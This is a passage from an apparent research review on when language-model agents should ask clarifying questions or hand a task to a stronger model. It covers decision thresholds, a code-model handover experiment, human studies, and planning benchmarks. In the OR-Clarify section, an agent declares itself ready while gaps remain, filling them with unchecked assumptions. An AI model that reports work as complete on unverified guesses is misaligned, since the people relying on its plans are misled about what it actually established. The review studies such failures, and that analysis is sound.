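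This formula compares only two options, so it omits the option of writing a little more before deciding. Shaikh proves that the best policy is also a threshold on b at each step, and computes it by backward induction. The two sets of thresholds can differ a lot. In a simulation with 40 steps, the small model was right 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%, with κ = 0.002, γ = 0.15 and L = 1. The formula's threshold starts at 0.828, above the initial belief of 0.60, so it sent 62% of tasks to the stronger model after one step. The best thresholds stay below 0.1 until the last step, because gathering more evidence carries only a small penalty.

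In the next table, total cost is the cost of steps and handovers plus the loss from errors.

| Policy | Correct answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.1% | 0.479 |
| Stronger model only | 90.1% | 0.249 |
| Formula above | 93.4% | 0.195 |
| Best constant threshold | 95.8% | 0.153 |
| Optimal policy | 96.0% | 0.151 |

Now suppose the model acts on a belief b̂ that differs from the correct belief b. Shaikh shows that, at the formula's threshold,

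excess cost ≤ L × E|b − b̂|.

A wrong belief does harm only if it falls on the other side of the threshold from the right one. The difference in cost between the two options is zero at the threshold and grows by L for each unit of belief away from it. Because the threshold lies between the two beliefs, the right belief is no further from the threshold than from the wrong belief, so the extra cost is at most L times the distance between the two beliefs.

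The same argument applies to asking the manager, which costs 0.5. The agent should ask when its belief is below 0.95, and the beliefs 0.85 and 0.97 are on opposite sides of this threshold. The excess cost is 10 × (0.95 − 0.85) = 1.00, and the bound is 10 × 0.12 = 1.20. At other thresholds the bound needs an extra term. Shaikh first claimed that no extra term was needed, but retracted the claim with a counterexample in which an error of 0.02 in the belief leads to an excess cost of 0.26.

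Good calibration on average doesn't guarantee a small excess cost. Suppose half of all managers want fiscal quarters with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.71. An agent that states 0.85 for everyone is perfectly calibrated. If a question costs 2, the agent never asks, although asking the second group would gain 0.9 each time. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), which also penalises an agent for ignoring what it could know.

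Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. The bound doesn't establish this, because it compares the agent with one that has the right belief but uses the same threshold. Even with exact beliefs, the formula's cost in the table is 0.044 higher than the optimal policy's.

Wrong beliefs reduced performance in the simulation. When 30% of the small model's failures gave the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model handed over less often. Part of that loss would remain even with perfect calibration, because cases with the same signals can't be told apart. Treating correlated signals as independent, as the agent with the copied files did, raised the total cost only from 0.153 to 0.158.

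### The code experiment

Shaikh made three predictions before testing the idea on real models:

1. Handing over during the work would beat choosing a model beforehand and routing by confidence afterwards, at equal cost.
2. The belief would get better at separating successes from failures as the answer progressed.
3. The advantage over other methods would shrink as calibration got worse.

The test used 257 short programming tasks, with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B as the small model and the 7B version as the stronger one. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the stronger one 80.9%. The stronger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, so q was far lower on these tasks than on average.

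Shaikh reports that the first two predictions held but does not test the third. Handing over during the work reached about 75% accuracy with 30% fewer generated tokens than letting the small model finish and then rerunning its least confident answers. The belief's probability of ranking a success above a failure started near chance and rose to 76% by the end.

Both confirmations are weaker than they sound. The first prediction refers to a system that chooses a model beforehand, but the test didn't include one. The second prediction was a steady rise, but the actual rise had a plateau in the middle. The calculation of the saving also treats a token from the stronger model as equal to one from the small model, though the stronger model has more than four times as many parameters. Shaikh says the method needed about as much computation as the small model alone, but that is true only of the number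 of tokens.

The experiment also used a constant threshold, so it didn't test the optimal policy. Shaikh acknowledges this, and that the experiment used only one pair of models, one set of tasks and one run. In the simulation, the best constant threshold was almost as good as the optimal policy, so the gain from the full calculation may be small in practice too.

### How closely people follow expected regret

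People rarely know exact probabilities and costs either. The two experiments by Tsvilodub and colleagues, with 125 and 120 participants, suggest that people respond to both, but not very precisely.

In the model for the first experiment, a person first decides whether to ask and only then, if not, which answer to give. With R for the expected regret of the best direct answer, the probability of asking is

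1 / (1 + exp[−s(R − r₀)]).

The best fit had s = 3.60 and r₀ = 0.18. The table applies the average fitted values to the four conditions.

| List of options | Customer's goal | Probability of the less likely goal | Penalty for the full list | R | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Unclear | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Long | Fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Short | Unclear | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
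| Short | Fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The model reproduces the interaction in the data, where uncertainty led to more questions only if the safe answer was long. It predicted the answers in held-out trials better than three rival models did. One rival left out the penalty for the full list, one left out the uncertainty, and one averaged regret over all possible answers instead of using the best one.

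The first two rivals are easy to beat because they predict the same rate of questions in every condition. Without the penalty, the full list has no regret, and without uncertainty, neither does the right short list. Their failure shows that people take account of both factors. But a simpler rule that combined the two might do as well as expected regret, and Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't test one. Their model also didn't account for a habit of choosing whichever option the text mentioned last.

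In the second experiment, the ratings for asking levelled off beyond two possibilities, both when a mistake was trivial and when it was serious. Tsvilodub and colleagues interpret this as a soft threshold for asking. Taken literally, however, their formula predicts a further rise, from a 0.76 probability of asking when the chance of a mistake is one half to 0.85 when it is two thirds.

The interaction between ambiguity and the seriousness of mistakes was also weak. Ambiguity raised the rating by 21 points when mistakes were serious and by 19 when they weren't, with widely overlapping intervals. Expected regret would predict a clear difference between the two.

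Asking whenever something is unclear has an advantage over all the rules in the first table because it doesn't depend on whether the belief is 0.85 or 0.97. It goes wrong when a question costs more than its answer is worth, as with a manager who charges 2 for an answer worth 1.5.

### Scoring a question by the regret of not knowing

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measure how much each missing fact matters to an agent's plan, whereas tests of language-model agents usually count how many missing facts the agent recovers. Their benchmark has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans or rostering nurses. The agent gets a request and incomplete records, and an "operator" knows several facts about the day that the records lack. The operator answers only questions about specific things, so the agent learns nothing by asking "any other constraints?"

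The loss ℓ of a plan is 1 if nobody can carry it out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. The regret of not knowing a fact h is

Δ(h) = min over a of max {ℓ(a, without h), ℓ(a, with h)}.

This is minimax regret with two readings, one in which the fact holds and one in which the records are right. If the records showed "calendar" and the manager wanted "fiscal", Δ would be 1 for an agent that can prepare only one version and 0.3 for an agent that can prepare both.

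A task about blending sweets shows why a fact can matter to the profit but not to the plan. With all of today's facts, the best blend earns $2,800. With the old price of glucose syrup, the best profit would appear to be $3,250, and with the old price of maltose, $5,110. An agent that missed the new syrup price would be wrong about the profit but would still choose the best blend, so its regret is 0. The new maltose price changes the best blend, and missing it gives a regret of 0.093. No plan could have avoided most of the fall in profit, and Savage's subtraction removes that part.

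The regret from not knowing a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task with two vehicles that collect passengers, not knowing the first vehicle's earlier return time has a regret of 0.353 on its own, but only 0.007 once the agent knows everything else. Not knowing about a 25-minute limit on each ride has no regret on its own, but a regret of 0.141 once the agent knows the rest.

Many of the facts that matter have a "twin", a fact of the same kind, but about something else, that doesn't change the best plan. An agent that understands its problem should ask about the fact that matters more often than about its twin. Tang and colleagues tested four models with a simulated operator. In the table, "loss" refers to the first plan, before any feedback.

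| Model | Questions per task | Loss | Loss if told everything | Asked about facts that matter | Asked about twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 39% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 36% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 2% | 0% |

All four models could plan fairly well when they had the facts, but they didn't ask about most of the important ones. GPT-6.1 Sol's first plan was impossible to carry out in 58% of tasks. On 17 larger tasks, it asked an average of 11.2 questions, which covered about 24% of the important facts and 21% of the twins. Asking more questions didn't help it because it couldn't tell which ones to ask.

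The comparison with twins judges the models a little too harshly, because the label uses the true answer, which the agent doesn't have when it decides whether to ask. A return time of 10:40 for the second vehicle may not affect the plan even though 9:00 would have ruined it, so asking could have been sensible. Similarly, if the manager wants the fiscal version the agent would have prepared anyway, the answer changes nothing, but the question was still worth 1.5 beforehand. This problem doesn't affect the high loss of the first plans.

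### Stopping before the facts are complete

*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents OR-Clarify, a benchmark for examining more closely when agents stop gathering information. It also uses planning problems, but the agent only has to gather the facts that determine the form of the mathematical model. A description is complete if every plausible way of filling in its gaps leads to the same form. For instance, a delivery request that doesn't say whether the courier must return to the depot is incomplete.

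The benchmark has 100 cases with 178 hidden facts in total. The agent can question a simulated user, who volunteers nothing, and the agent declares when it is ready. The main score is the share of runs in which the agent asks about every core fact; minor facts don't count. The best model on its own, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 58%.

Ge and colleagues also tried a method that keeps a running list of unresolved gaps and bases its questions on that list. With open questions, this raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 47% to 54%. The agent declared itself ready in 98.8% of runs, and an automated judge found that it had stopped too early in 40.6% of all runs. It had often filled a gap with an assumption it never checked. The list didn't prevent this because the agent could stop with gaps still open. Using a separate reviewer to check each decision to stop did no better, with a score of 49%.

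Here too, the agent sometimes missed the right reading. In one version, the agent offered three possible answers to each question and the user could write in another. None of the three was right in 132 of 1,129 such exchanges (12%). The score was 51% when the user could write in a correction and 45% when the user had to pick the closest of the three.

### Simulated users and chosen costs

A simulated user can make an agent look better at recovering from mistakes than it would be with people. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would fix it. An ordinary simulated operator did this in 7% of replies. Tang and colleagues then adjusted the simulation to match the human replies, which raised the figure to 48%. They used this version in their main tests.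 The participants weren't experts in the tasks, though. They read the facts from notes and could get hints about which fact a question was about.

The advice to deliver a best guess and wait for a correction depends on how much the correction reveals. If a task has only two possible readings, "that's wrong" identifies the right one, but if it has five, four remain. The simulated users in the tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues may therefore have made acting first look more attractive than it would be with real users.

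Experimenters also choose what a question costs, and that choice can determine which method scores best. When Ge and colleagues' agent offered possible answers, the list of gaps raised the score from 51% to 68%, but the number of questions rose from 2.4 to 10. If getting all the core facts is worth 1, the extra questions are worth asking only if each costs less than about 0.02. Ge and colleagues report the number of questions but assign them no cost, so their main score always favours asking more.

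Other studies leave the same gap. Dong and colleagues tried several penalties per question but chose them all themselves. Gulati and colleagues put no penalty on messages in their timing experiment, and Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't vary the burden of asking. Such tests can compare methods under the same conditions and show that an agent misses facts it could have had by asking, but a designer can't use them to learn how many questions a busy manager will answer before giving the report to somebody else.
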